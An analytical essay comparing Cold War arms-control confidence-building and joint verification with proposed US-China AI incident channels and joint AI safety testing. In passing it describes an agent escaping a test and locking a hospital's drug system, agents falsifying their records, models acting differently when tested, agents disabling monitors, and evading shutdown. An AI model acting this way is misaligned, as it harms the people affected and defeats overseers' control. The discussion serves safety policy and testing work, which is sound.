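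The banned acts were easy to see. A crew could photograph a ship crossing its bow or an aircraft diving at its deck, and bring the photographs to the next meeting. Neither navy had to prove what the other had intended. They did have to agree on where the rules applied, and in the Black Sea case they disagreed. China and the United States have the same disagreement over much larger areas, because China objects to foreign military surveillance up to 200 nautical miles from its coast.

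Regular meetings gave both navies a reason to save a complaint for discussion instead of retaliating at sea. They also created a routine that would continue unless someone decided to break it, which was part of the legal adviser's argument in 1980. Delegations were still meeting in Moscow in July 2018, four years after Russia annexed Crimea, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2018 Statement* (2018). Neither the hotline nor the early-warning centre, which never opened, created a comparable routine for leaders.

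### The three tests

Confidence-building measures easily pass the first of the three tests, since the two sides signed them while still disagreeing about which of them threatened peace. But both sides agreed that an accidental nuclear war was possible and would be terrible. A government that thinks an AI catastrophe is impossible doesn't share the equivalent belief about AI, so the Cold War cases are a better precedent for agreements about accidents that every government already recognises than for agreements about catastrophe.

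These measures restrained states to different degrees. The hotline required almost nothing of its parties and did not limit what they could do. The naval agreement ruled out some forms of harassment, which can be useful for disrupting a rival's flight operations and testing its responses. The Stockholm Document required the Soviet Union to give up some military secrecy. None of these measures reduced the number of weapons, and the superpowers kept adding warheads for more than twenty years after the hotline opened.

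Some of the measures led to stronger ones. The European Leadership Network's *Bilateral military agreements between NATO member states and the Soviet Union* lists twelve NATO countries, including the United States, that signed agreements on incidents at sea. In Europe, Helsinki's voluntary notices led to Stockholm's compulsory ones eleven years later. The Stockholm inspections were a precedent for the more intrusive inspections in the 1987 treaty that eliminated medium-range nuclear missiles. Gorbachev's change of policy probably explains the timing better than the earlier measures do, but those measures gave negotiators something to build on. Even Thomas Schelling, who had helped propose the hotline, complained in 1984 that it had led to few further preparations for calming a crisis.

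## Confidence-building measures for AI

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for warning each other about AI incidents. The two governments describe the danger differently and disagree about regulation, so the channel will test whether rivals can cooperate on AI without a shared view of it.

Researchers proposed such measures years earlier. In a 2021 report for a Washington think tank, Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre suggested an agreement on incidents between autonomous military systems, modelled on the naval one, and a promise to keep nuclear launches under human control. A 2023 workshop run by OpenAI and the University of California, Berkeley added measures for civilian models, including hotlines, shared incident reports and joint exercises. So far the two governments have taken up the hotline and the nuclear promise, which are among the least demanding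 of these proposals.

### What the two governments have agreed

President Biden and President Xi Jinping met in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the White House's wording. The Chinese government's account of the meeting included the same commitment. Both leaders gave up little by making it, since neither had shown any wish to let a machine make that decision. The commitment did not cover the systems that inform the decision. A president with ten minutes to react to a missile warning from an AI system would still make the decision himself, but almost everything he knew about the attack would come from that system.

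Agreement on AI more broadly took longer. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024, but they issued no joint statement and held no second round before Biden left office. The Trump administration started again through trade talks. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent made the proposal to Chinese officials in Manhattan on 20 September 2026 and kept chip export controls out of it. Four days later, China's commerce ministry announced that the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of the trade consultations (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the dialogue.

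Trump and Xi approved the plan at the White House that week. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes the Chinese foreign ministry as saying the two leaders would "establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" and a "China-US AI Dialogue" on risks and benefits. The White House described much the same outcome but called the subject "super intelligence", or SI. It also announced that both leaders had agreed to use that term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). Chinese officials kept writing "AI". The Trump administration uses SI to mean AI in general, so the difference does little harm for now. It could matter in a binding text, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting an incident could argue that an error-prone agent was not a superintelligence.

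The governments planned another exchange for November. Bessent said on 10 November that he expected them "to exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date of the dialogue as 27 November. Neither government seems to have published an account of it by early December, so it is unclear whether officials met, who attended, or whether they exchanged testing practices.

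Some of those practices would be easier to share than others. A government gives up little by explaining how it isolates an AI agent during a test, and it is safer if its rival's test environments also keep agents contained. But a list of questions for testing whether a model can help make a pathogen also shows a weapon-maker what to find out.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions. He described the scope both as "any military decisions" and as "major military actions", according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks included this agreement. In the Chinese account in Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued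 efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally for AI to remain under human control.

Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each strike. Until governments decide, an army could claim to comply by having one officer approve a week of automated attacks.

### Different views of the danger

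VOA reports that Trump has called AI "almost completely good", with "some bad elements", and that he opposes "any form of globalist regulation". When he agreed to the alert channel in September, he was still reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. China's foreign ministry wants a global system for governing AI, with the United Nations in the central role, according to the Chinese state news agency Xinhua.

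The United States and China also disagree about who is dangerous. Bessent told CNBC that American laboratories must keep their lead because it is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips, and two Chinese ministries objected.

Neither government seems to have published an estimate of how likely an AI catastrophe is, so the two are not negotiating from opposite positions on that question. Both accept that AI can cause serious accidents, which is enough for a warning channel but would not be enough for burdensome limits.

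### Following one notice

Suppose an American company is testing an agent's ability to find flaws in software. The agent gets out of the test environment and into the network of a hospital in Chengdu, where it locks the system that dispenses drugs.

The hospital's staff are the first to notice the attack. It looks to them like ordinary crime, and they cannot tell whether the intruder is a gang, a foreign intelligence service or an AI agent. The AI company has records that would answer this, but it may not have looked at them. Agents can also falsify their records, as OpenAI's did when they attacked Hugging Face. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), Bessent wants each side to be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its own models. That would not help if the company had noticed nothing. An agreement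 would also need to give China the right to ask whether the agent was American, and require the United States to make its companies check.

Someone then has to decide whether the event is serious enough to report. Stephen Wu, an investment fund manager, asked AFP whether an "incident" would mean a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash. The locked hospital is an easy case because patients are in danger. If the agent had only copied patient records, American officials might treat it as ordinary data theft, which governments rarely admit to one another. A reporting rule based on the agent's behaviour as well as the damage would make it harder for them to treat the copying that way.

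The notice now has to go from the company to the US government, then to Beijing, then to the hospital. If the company takes 24 hours to be certain, American officials take another 24 to check, and Chinese officials take 12 to find the right hospital, the warning arrives after two and a half days. It would be better for the time limit to begin when the company first has good reason to suspect its agent. The US government could send an unconfirmed warning within six hours and correct it later, though this would cause some false alarms.

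Who receives the message also matters, and EconoTimes notes that public statements do not identify who would staff the channel. Bessent and He can agree on a procedure, but a computer emergency team would be more useful for handling an urgent message at night. In 2013 the United States and Russia provided for both by setting up links for cyber incidents between their emergency teams, between their Nuclear Risk Reduction Centres and between senior officials. The Obama administration used the centres' link in October 2016 to warn Russia against interfering in the American election, so a channel designed to prevent misunderstanding can also carry accusations.

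The first message could be short. The hospital needs to know which network addresses the agent is using, what it seems to be doing and how to cut it off, and the Chinese government needs to know that nobody ordered an attack. The company could withhold the model's name and the purpose of the test. It is harder to decide how to disclose the software flaw that let the agent in. The hospital must repair the flaw, but Chinese intelligence could use it against American hospitals that run the same software. Since 2021, China has required makers of network products to report flaws to the government within two days, so American officials would assume that the Chinese government would learn of this one. They could tell the software's maker first and send the hospital a temporary fix.

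China would then disconnect the hospital's system and ask the United States to shut the agent down. It might also want to break into the American servers running the agent, which Washington could easily mistake for a separate attack. The agreement could require the receiving government to request a shutdown first, and to take no action abroad for 12 hours if the other side is cooperating.

The parties would also have to decide whether China could publish the notice or cite it as grounds for sanctions. If it could, American lawyers would advise writing as little as possible. Officials would be more willing to send a notice if the agreement had a clause, similar to Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty, saying that doing so does not admit legal responsibility. The hospital would then need some other way to claim compensation.

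### Where the comparison with ships and missiles fails

An AI agent is harder to trace to a country than a warship, which flies a flag. The agent may work through rented servers in several countries, so network addresses recorded in Chengdu might point to Singapore. The model's origin does not show who is responsible either. Chinese companies publish the weights of many of their models, and a criminal in a third country could build an agent on one without anyone in China knowing. If each government had to report every incident involving its country's models, China would have to report events it could not observe. A workable rule would probably assign the duty to report to the country where the operator or the servers are, and would leave some incidents that no country has to report.

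A navy also learns about a collision from its own crew, while a government has to learn about an escaped agent from a company, which may fear lawsuits and a falling share price. This changes how the other government should interpret silence. Suppose that, before hearing anything, China puts the chance that the hospital attack was deliberate at 30%. After a real accident, the United States gives notice in time in 60% of cases, because companies often miss the problem or hide it. After a deliberate attack, it sends a false notice as cover in 20% of cases. If no notice arrives, the chance of a deliberate attack is

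(0.3 × 0.8) ÷ (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.4) = 46%.

The table compares this with a case in which American law makes companies report so reliably that notice follows 95% of accidents.

| How often notice follows an accident | Chance the attack was deliberate, after a notice | Chance the attack was deliberate, after silence |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12.5% | 46% |
| 95% | 8% | 87% |

When companies report unreliably, more than half of missing notices have an innocent explanation, and China would be wrong to treat one as an admission of guilt. As with military exercises, a missing notice is much more alarming when reporting is reliable. Governments should therefore strengthen their own reporting laws before anyone draws conclusions from a missing notice. They should also agree on a procedure for following up when no notice arrives.

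Notifying a rival of a missile launch reveals little, because the rival's satellites and radar would detect the missile anyway. But a report of an AI incident could be how a rival first learns of a model that can escape a test and defeat a hospital's security. A government would be even less willing to report an incident involving an agent that belonged to its own military or intelligence services. States may therefore not report the incidents most likely to start a war.

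The United States and China are still working on the older problem of accidents involving ships and aircraft. Their officers discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026 and unsafe encounters in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026). The two countries are also negotiating a memorandum on accident prevention, but disagreement among US officials has slowed progress. Rules for AI agents could easily take longer, since the facts are much harder to establish.

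### What critics and supporters expect

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told AFP that a grand bargain or arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He thinks Trump is willing to talk partly out of confidence that the United States is ahead. That would mean the dialogue could lose American support if China caught up, which is when a misunderstanding might be most dangerous.

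Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council agrees with Trump and Xi that humans should stay in charge of military AI, but told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on machine recommendations unless governments set clear limits. He expects fatal AI mistakes to recur "until a catastrophic error forces everyone to reconsider". TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

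The researcher Christopher LaRoche, writing in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in November 2026, called a hotline potentially "a step in the right direction". He was worried about a case much like the hospital example, in which neither government has a clear way to assure the other that no deliberate attack is under way. A hotline could help with that even if it never led to a treaty. Officials who meet regularly also learn whom to call and how the other side writes a warning, which is hard to work out during an emergency.

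The United States and China have hardly begun to form that habit. Their AI dialogue is part of the trade talks, so it has the attention of senior officials, but a quarrel over chips or minerals could stop it. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the trade truce has a January deadline and that China has threatened countermeasures against the latest chip restrictions. It also quotes Trump telling Xi that they would never have a problem "as long as you and I are in charge". The two governments could start building a routine like that of the American and Soviet navies by having the same two offices exchange test messages every week. They could do this without agreeing on how dangerous AI is or revealing anything about anyone's models.

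## Investigating the danger jointly

The American and Soviet navies cooperated without either changing its mind about the other. Governments that disagree about AI could go further by studying the danger together to see whether their disagreement shrinks.

In a joint investigation, the parties who disagree design or carry out the research themselves, so each has a reason to trust the result. A scientific assessment, by contrast, mostly reviews work that other people have published. A careful review of an experiment won't much reassure a government that distrusts the laboratory that ran it, but the government might be reassured if its own scientists had chosen the instruments and watched the readings. Researchers have a similar practice called adversarial collaboration, in which opposing scientists "jointly design decisive tests" (Mellers, Yuan and colleagues, *AI assists adversarial collaboration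 in debate on minority salience*).

The case for investigating AI this way has three premises:

- The dispute is at least partly about facts.
- The parties can agree in advance on what would change their minds.
- Results from shared methods are harder to dismiss.

The dispute over AI probably meets the first condition. *Why They Disagree*, a working paper on opinions voiced on a popular podcast, sorts the premises on which AI optimists and pessimists differ into definitional, factual, causal and moral ones. Experiments can test some of the factual and causal premises, such as whether a model that obeys its monitor on easy tasks also obeys it on hard ones. Experiments cannot settle how much risk is worth taking for wealth or military strength.

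The other two premises are harder to judge from AI alone, because rival states have not yet run a large joint investigation into its dangers. The best evidence comes from attempts to detect secret nuclear tests.

### The network that experts agreed on in 1958

In the late 1950s the United States wanted a working system of controls before it signed a ban on nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union wanted the ban first. President Eisenhower proposed in April 1958 that scientists work out whether anyone could detect violations. Khrushchev objected that a ban was a political matter, not a scientific one, but accepted the proposal in May. Experts from four Western and four communist countries met in Geneva from 1 July to 21 August.

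The experts found most kinds of test fairly easy to detect. Underground tests were the exception, because the only signal that reaches a distant observer is a seismic wave, and earthquakes produce those too. Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*, explain the one method the experts accepted for telling explosions from earthquakes. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction, so the ground at every station should first move up, whereas in an earthquake the ground at some stations first moves down. The Western experts pointed out that anyone could make downward motion look upward by switching a few wires in a seismograph, so it mattered who ran the stations.

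The delegations proposed networks of different sizes. The Soviet Union wanted 100 to 110 posts. Two American physicists calculated that it would take about 650 posts to identify 90% of explosions of one kiloton (the force of a thousand tons of TNT) or more. William Penney, the head of the British delegation, suggested 160 to 170 posts on land and ten ships, which he thought would identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of events that the network could not identify. The Soviet side estimated that there would be 20 of these a year, and the American side estimated 100.

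The experts recommended a network, usually counted as 170 posts, based on Penney's plan. They had data from only one contained underground explosion, a 1.7-kiloton American test called Rainier. They left open whether a suspicious event would automatically lead to an inspection or each country could veto one.

### How the agreement broke down

In October 1958, just before the three nuclear powers stopped testing, the United States exploded several more bombs underground in Nevada. The following January its negotiators told the Soviet side that, based on the new data, the agreed network would reliably identify only explosions of about 20 kilotons or more, not five. Carl Romney, a US Air Force seismologist, told Congress that 700 to 3,000 earthquakes a year would be indistinguishable from a five-kiloton explosion.

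Matters got worse when Albert Latter, a physicist at the RAND Corporation, calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough underground cavity would weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. A 300-kiloton bomb might then look like a one-kiloton bomb.

Soviet, American and British experts met again in November and December 1959 to discuss the new evidence. According to Barth, in *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations*, the two main delegations drew different lines through almost the same data. If *Y* is a bomb's yield in kilotons and *M* the seismic magnitude it produces, the formulas were:

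- American: *M* = 3.65 + log *Y*
- Soviet: *M* = 4.2 + ⅔ log *Y*

The two formulas give the same magnitude for a bomb of about 45 kilotons, but for a one-kiloton bomb the American formula gives 3.65 and the Soviet one 4.2. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so a difference of 0.55 means about 3.5 times as many earthquakes that could hide a small test. The American delegation estimated 25,000 such earthquakes a year. The Soviet delegation began with 7,400, which is about what its formula implies, and ended with 3,000.

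Much of the difference came from a disagreement over which readings to count. Seismic waves arrive weakly at stations roughly 1,000 to 2,000 kilometres away, and the Soviet seismologist Yurii Riznichenko wanted to leave out most of those readings. Leaving them out raised the average for the largest explosion from 4.8 to 5.1. The American statistician John Tukey replied that his profession would look at anyone who did this "in a very peculiar way".

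Barth found that every scientist's position matched his nationality, but he found no evidence that either government had told its scientists to distort the data. Some scientists argued against their own political preferences. Hans Bethe, for example, an American physicist who wanted a test ban, helped present the theory of muffled explosions because he thought it was correct.

The 1959 meeting is weaker evidence against joint investigation than it first appears, because the United States had collected the data alone. The Americans used a somewhat different type of seismograph in Nevada from the one the experts had specified in 1958, which gave the Soviet delegation a reason to reject the results. The two sides also had not agreed beforehand on which readings to exclude, and by the time they discussed it, each knew which answer would suit its government.

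Later evidence supported the Soviet side on detection. Richards and Zavales report that by the early 1970s the number of earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China that seismologists might mistake for a five-kiloton test was about zero a year. Romney had predicted 100 to 500. The Americans were right that muffling works. In a 1966 test, a salt cavity reduced the signal about seventyfold, although digging such a cavity was slow and expensive.

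### What seismologists could not decide

By August 1962 better data suggested that only 10 to 15 large seismic events in the Soviet Union each year would remain unidentified. The negotiators were still arguing about how many of these to inspect.

Suppose there are 12 suspicious events in a year and one is a secret test. If inspectors choose three events at random, they have a 25% chance of picking the test. With seven inspections, the chance is 58%. If three of the 12 events are secret tests, the chance of catching at least one is 62% with three inspections and 95% with seven.

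Seismologists were able to reduce the 12. But whether a 62% chance of being caught would deter a government depends on what it hopes to gain from testing and how much it fears exposure. The Soviet Union also had to decide how much spying it would risk by admitting inspectors, and Kennedy had to consider what the Senate would accept. In 1963 the three powers settled for a partial ban that still allowed underground tests.

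### Twenty years of trials

Occasional meetings of experts continued in Geneva until 1973. Two Swedish researchers, Hans Israelsson and Ola Dahlman, then concluded that such meetings would never produce anything concrete without a permanent group and a clear mandate. At Sweden's suggestion, the disarmament conference created the Group of Scientific Experts in July 1976. Governments asked the group to design a global seismic network, including its communications and data centres, but they would decide for themselves whether such a network would be good enough for a treaty.

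Console (2025), in *The GSE Story*, who took part, describes three global trials.

| Trial | What the participants exchanged |
|---|---|
| 1984 | Mainly the times and strengths of signals, sent over channels built for weather reports |
| 1991 | Full recordings as well, analysed at centres in Canberra, Moscow, Stockholm and Arlington, Virginia |
| 1995–2000 | Continuous data from more than 50 countries, sent to one prototype centre in Arlington |

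The trials mostly used natural earthquakes, so governments could test the network without revealing anything about their bombs. Soviet and American scientists kept meeting even when relations between their countries were at their worst in the 1980s. By the time governments began negotiating a full test ban in 1994, they already had a design that engineers from many countries had tested.

The group had the advantage of a stable problem. The speed of a seismic wave through rock did not change between 1976 and 1996.

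### Measuring each other's explosions

The United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1974 to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, but they had still not ratified the treaty in the 1980s, when the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of probably exceeding the limit. Much of the argument was about geology, because the rock under the Soviet test site in Kazakhstan transmits seismic waves better than the rock under Nevada.

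Richards and Zavales give later formulas for the two sites:

- Nevada: *m* = 3.92 + 0.81 log *Y*
- Kazakhstan: *m* = 4.45 + 0.75 log *Y*

A permitted Soviet test of 150 kilotons would therefore have a magnitude of about 6.1. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would estimate its yield at roughly 470 kilotons. American analysts knew they had to correct for this but disagreed about how much.

The governments also wanted different measuring methods. The *Los Angeles Times* article *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests* reports that Washington insisted on a method called CORRTEX, while Moscow preferred seismic measurements. *Test ban compliance*, an article in *Science*, explains that CORRTEX technicians bury a cable in a hole about 50 feet from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable, and how fast this happens indicates the yield. CORRTEX is probably more accurate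 than seismic measurements from thousands of kilometres away, but it brings foreign technicians very close to a nuclear weapon.

In December 1987 the two governments stopped arguing about which method was better and agreed to try both on the same explosions. They carried out the Joint Verification Experiment in Nevada on 17 August 1988 and in Kazakhstan on 14 September, and each side measured both blasts. In June 1990 they signed new protocols on verification, and the 1974 treaty took effect that December.

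The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the experiment with bringing about ratification. It certainly removed a technical obstacle, and van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, find that the negotiations of 1982 to 1990 changed attitudes to Soviet compliance. But the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment* attributes the experiment itself to the thaw under Gorbachev. Few scientists could have persuaded an earlier Soviet leader to let Americans dig next to Soviet bombs. The treaty also took effect late, seven weeks after the Soviet Union's last nuclear test.

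### What the record shows about delay

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 provides for 170 seismic stations, the same number the experts had recommended 38 years earlier.

| Date | What experts reported | What governments did |
|---|---|---|
| 1958 | 170 posts would identify 90% of explosions of 5 kilotons or more | Began negotiating a full ban |
| 1959 | Americans: only about 20 kilotons; Soviets: no reason to change the estimate | Settled in 1963 for a ban that allowed underground tests |
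| Late 1960s | Existing methods matched what the United States had wanted in 1963 | Continued testing, with a 150-kiloton limit from 1974 |
| 1988 | Each side could measure the other's explosions | Brought the 1974 treaty into force in 1990 |
| 1996 | The planned network would detect events down to about magnitude 3.25, well under one kiloton unless muffled | Adopted a full ban that has not taken effect |

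Scientific doubt can explain the failure to ban underground tests in the early 1960s, but not most of the delay that followed. Governments had adequate monitoring methods by the end of that decade and carried out more than 1,500 underground tests after 1963, partly because they wanted new weapons. When the US Senate rejected the full ban in 1999, opponents still argued that nobody could verify it. In an earlier study of seismic monitoring, OTA, then the technology office of the US Congress, had treated how small an explosion monitors could confidently detect as a technical question, and whether that was good enough to verify a treaty as part of the political debate.

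The joint investigations clearly pass the first of the three tests used for every historical case, because scientists worked together while their governments disagreed. They do less well on the second, since they restrained very little by themselves, although opening a nuclear test site to a rival's technicians was a real concession. They do well on the third, because the 1990 protocols and the 1996 monitoring system both used what the joint work had produced.

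### Sceptics and worriers in one study

The Forecasting Research Institute tried adversarial collaboration on AI risk in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical, and published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. The worried participants were all experts in the field. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, people with outstanding records at predicting world events, and two were experts.

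Over eight weeks, the participants read background material, argued online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this, and the median worried participant spent 31. They estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for at least a million years.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end |
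|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Worried group | 25% | 20% |

Even the fall in the worried group's estimates had little to do with persuasion. Of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates, three said they did so because politicians and the public were paying more attention to AI after the release of GPT-4.

Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not seem to explain the result. Both groups expected AI to outperform people at nearly all economically relevant thinking by 2100, but they disagreed about what would follow. The median worried participant expected that in 2045 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted arguments with many theoretical steps. The worried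 group started from the history of more intelligent species wiping out less intelligent ones.

The participants also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that the answer would, on average, narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics would respond to demonstrations of harmful behaviour, while the worried group would respond to progress in making AI systems reliably follow human intentions. A study designed to convince one group might therefore not persuade the other.

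This is discouraging for the second premise. The participants could identify evidence that would change their minds, but most of the dispute concerned events too far off to test. However, the study recruited people because they disagreed strongly, and had them exchange arguments and forecasts instead of running experiments together. The study therefore provides little evidence of how they would respond to a surprising result from an experiment they had designed themselves.

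The groups could still have agreed on some measures without moving any closer on the risk. Several sceptics thought their own estimates were worryingly high, and one wrote that a 1% risk and a 25% risk should lead to the same policy. The sceptics' median estimate was 0.12%, just above the 0.1% needed to justify a cheap precaution in the earlier example.

*Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg, 2025) is a journal version of the same experiment, and nobody seems to have published a repeat. Researchers could easily question the same 22 people again. The attack on Hugging Face has since come close to the kind of demonstration the sceptics asked for. If their estimates have barely changed, governments should expect less from research meant to reveal warning signs.

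### Joint tests by national institutes

National AI safety institutes have already run tests together. In November 2024, institutes from the United States, Britain and Singapore led a trial on Meta's Llama 3.1 and found that small differences in test setup could change the result. The same problem arose with the seismographs in 1959, but the AI testers discovered it while they were still on good terms and had no treaty at stake.

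In early 2025, the institutes tested two openly available models in ten languages, including Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. They used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts on subjects such as crime, privacy and attempts to bypass safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The institutes also had people check answers that an AI system had graded, and found that the reliability of its grades varied.

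Later in 2025 they moved on to testing whether AI agents leaked sensitive information, helped with fraud or could carry out cyberattacks. They focused on whether the tests were sound, since methods for testing agents were still new, and did not try to rank the models.

These exercises are evidence that institutes can run a common test and learn from their differences. They are much weaker evidence that rivals could do the same, because China does not belong to the network and no member had much to lose if a particular model did badly.

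### The Singapore Consensus

Chinese and American researchers have gone further in agreeing on what to study. More than 100 people from 13 countries met in Singapore on 18 and 19 May 2026, and the meeting led to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), published that July. Contributors included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, and of the Chinese organisations Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Shanghai AI Lab. Officials from the British, Japanese and South Korean AI institutes also took part, as did two researchers from a Chinese government institute. Nobody from a US government agency is on the list of contributors, all of whom took part in a personal capacity.

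The contributors sorted the research into assessing risks, building safer systems, controlling systems in use and helping society withstand failures. Their priorities for loss of control include tests that still work when a model detects that it is being tested, clear definitions of unacceptable behaviour, and ways to check AI systems that supervise other AI systems. They argue that competitors can share some of this work without losing much, as the aircraft makers Boeing and Airbus do with safety information.

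An agreed list of questions is only the first stage of a joint investigation. The 1958 experts went further and specified instruments and a network. The Singapore contributors agreed on their list by revising a draft until it reflected broad consensus, much as assessment writers do, but nobody has to run or pay for the experiments. The list is still useful to a government that wants to propose a study, because the other side's researchers have already agreed that the question matters.

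### What a joint American and Chinese study could test

The two governments planned in late 2026 to exchange practices for testing models. A joint study would require them to run the same tests and compare results. Companies in both countries publish the weights of some models, so researchers could learn a good deal about loss of control without access to secret systems.

| Question | What the researchers would use | What could stay secret |
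|---|---|---|
| Does an agent switch off a monitor that blocks its task? | Published models in a simulated office network | Unreleased models |
| Does a model behave differently when it recognises a test? | The same tasks with and without clues that they are tests | The tests each government uses on its own models |
| Can testers find a hidden fault? | Small models in which another team has planted a harmless fault | How companies train their best models |
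| Do large groups of agents break rules that one agent would follow? | Published models on sealed computers | Real software flaws and attack tools |

Research on hidden faults could help with conditional commitments. There are no confirmed cases of the danger against which to measure how often a test detects it, but researchers can plant a known fault and count how often testers miss it or report one that isn't there. A planted fault may be easier to find than one that arises by itself, so these figures would probably make the tests look more reliable than they are.

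The researchers should fix the number of runs and the rules for counting incidents before they see any results. Suppose American sceptics expect an agent to disable its monitor in fewer than one run in 1,000, and Chinese researchers expect more than one in 100. They agree to run the test 1,000 times and to treat five or more incidents as support for the higher figure. If the true rate is one in 1,000, they will wrongly favour the higher figure less than 0.4% of the time. If it is one in 100, they will wrongly favour the lower figure about 3% of the time. The national positions could just as easily be reversed, which is a good reason to choose the rule first.

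Each country could run the tests in its own laboratory with visitors from the other country present, while a team in a third country, such as Singapore, repeated a sample. If this worked, the two countries could copy the Joint Verification Experiment and let visitors bring a test to a closed model. The host would keep control of the computers and release only the counts both countries had agreed to share. The 1990 protocols similarly let the host fit a device that stopped the visitors' equipment from collecting information unrelated to the explosion's yield.

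The choice of scientists would matter as much as the study's design. Futurism reports that prominent Western and Chinese scientists have jointly warned that loss of human control of AI could be catastrophic. They would be the easiest to recruit, but a study run only by them would not convince a sceptical government, so it should also include scientists who expect to find no danger.

Published models are also three to twelve months behind the best closed ones, according to the Singapore contributors. And even if the participants agreed on how often a model misbehaves in a simulated office, they could still disagree about whether that misbehaviour could ever lead to a catastrophe.

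### Whether study becomes delay

Khrushchev suspected in 1958 that technical talks were a way to put off a ban. A government that profits from AI could likewise use a joint study to delay an agreement, by asking for another experiment whenever the results were inconvenient.

How long a study takes depends heavily on its question. The Group of Scientific Experts took twenty years to design and test a global system. The Joint Verification Experiment took nine months from the agreement to the second explosion, because it only had to test whether two methods could measure the yield of a bomb. Research on AI would have to be closer to the experiment in scope and length, since the UN panel's figures imply that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles at least once in nine months.

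Governments could also halt an activity while research into its dangers continues. The nuclear powers stopped testing in late 1958, but the Soviet Union used the pause to prepare the tests it began in 1961. An American panel later concluded that much of the preliminary research for those tests had taken place during those three years. A temporary halt to an activity may therefore need checks on preparations for resuming it.

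It would be simpler to set a deadline and decide beforehand what happens if the study is inconclusive, as the tuna commission did when it agreed to cut the catch if its members failed to adopt a rule.

### Whether shared methods spread capability

The other worry is that scientists who study a danger together will teach each other how to create it. In 1960 the United States proposed nuclear explosions for seismic research. The Soviet Union feared that the Americans would use them to develop weapons, and the Pentagon was planning to add experiments on weapons effects. The following year the United States offered to seek a law that would let Soviet scientists look inside the devices. The two governments never agreed on safeguards, and the United States postponed the explosions indefinitely.

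The risk of joint research on AI varies greatly with the subject. Studying whether models can help someone make a pathogen or break into a power grid would require dangerous questions and tools, so each national institute should probably run those tests separately. A study of whether an agent obeys its monitor reveals much less that a rival could use as a weapon, but a careless developer might still use the shared tests to train a model to pass them without making it any safer. Each government could guard against this by keeping some tests secret and checking whether models that pass the shared tests also pass the secret ones.
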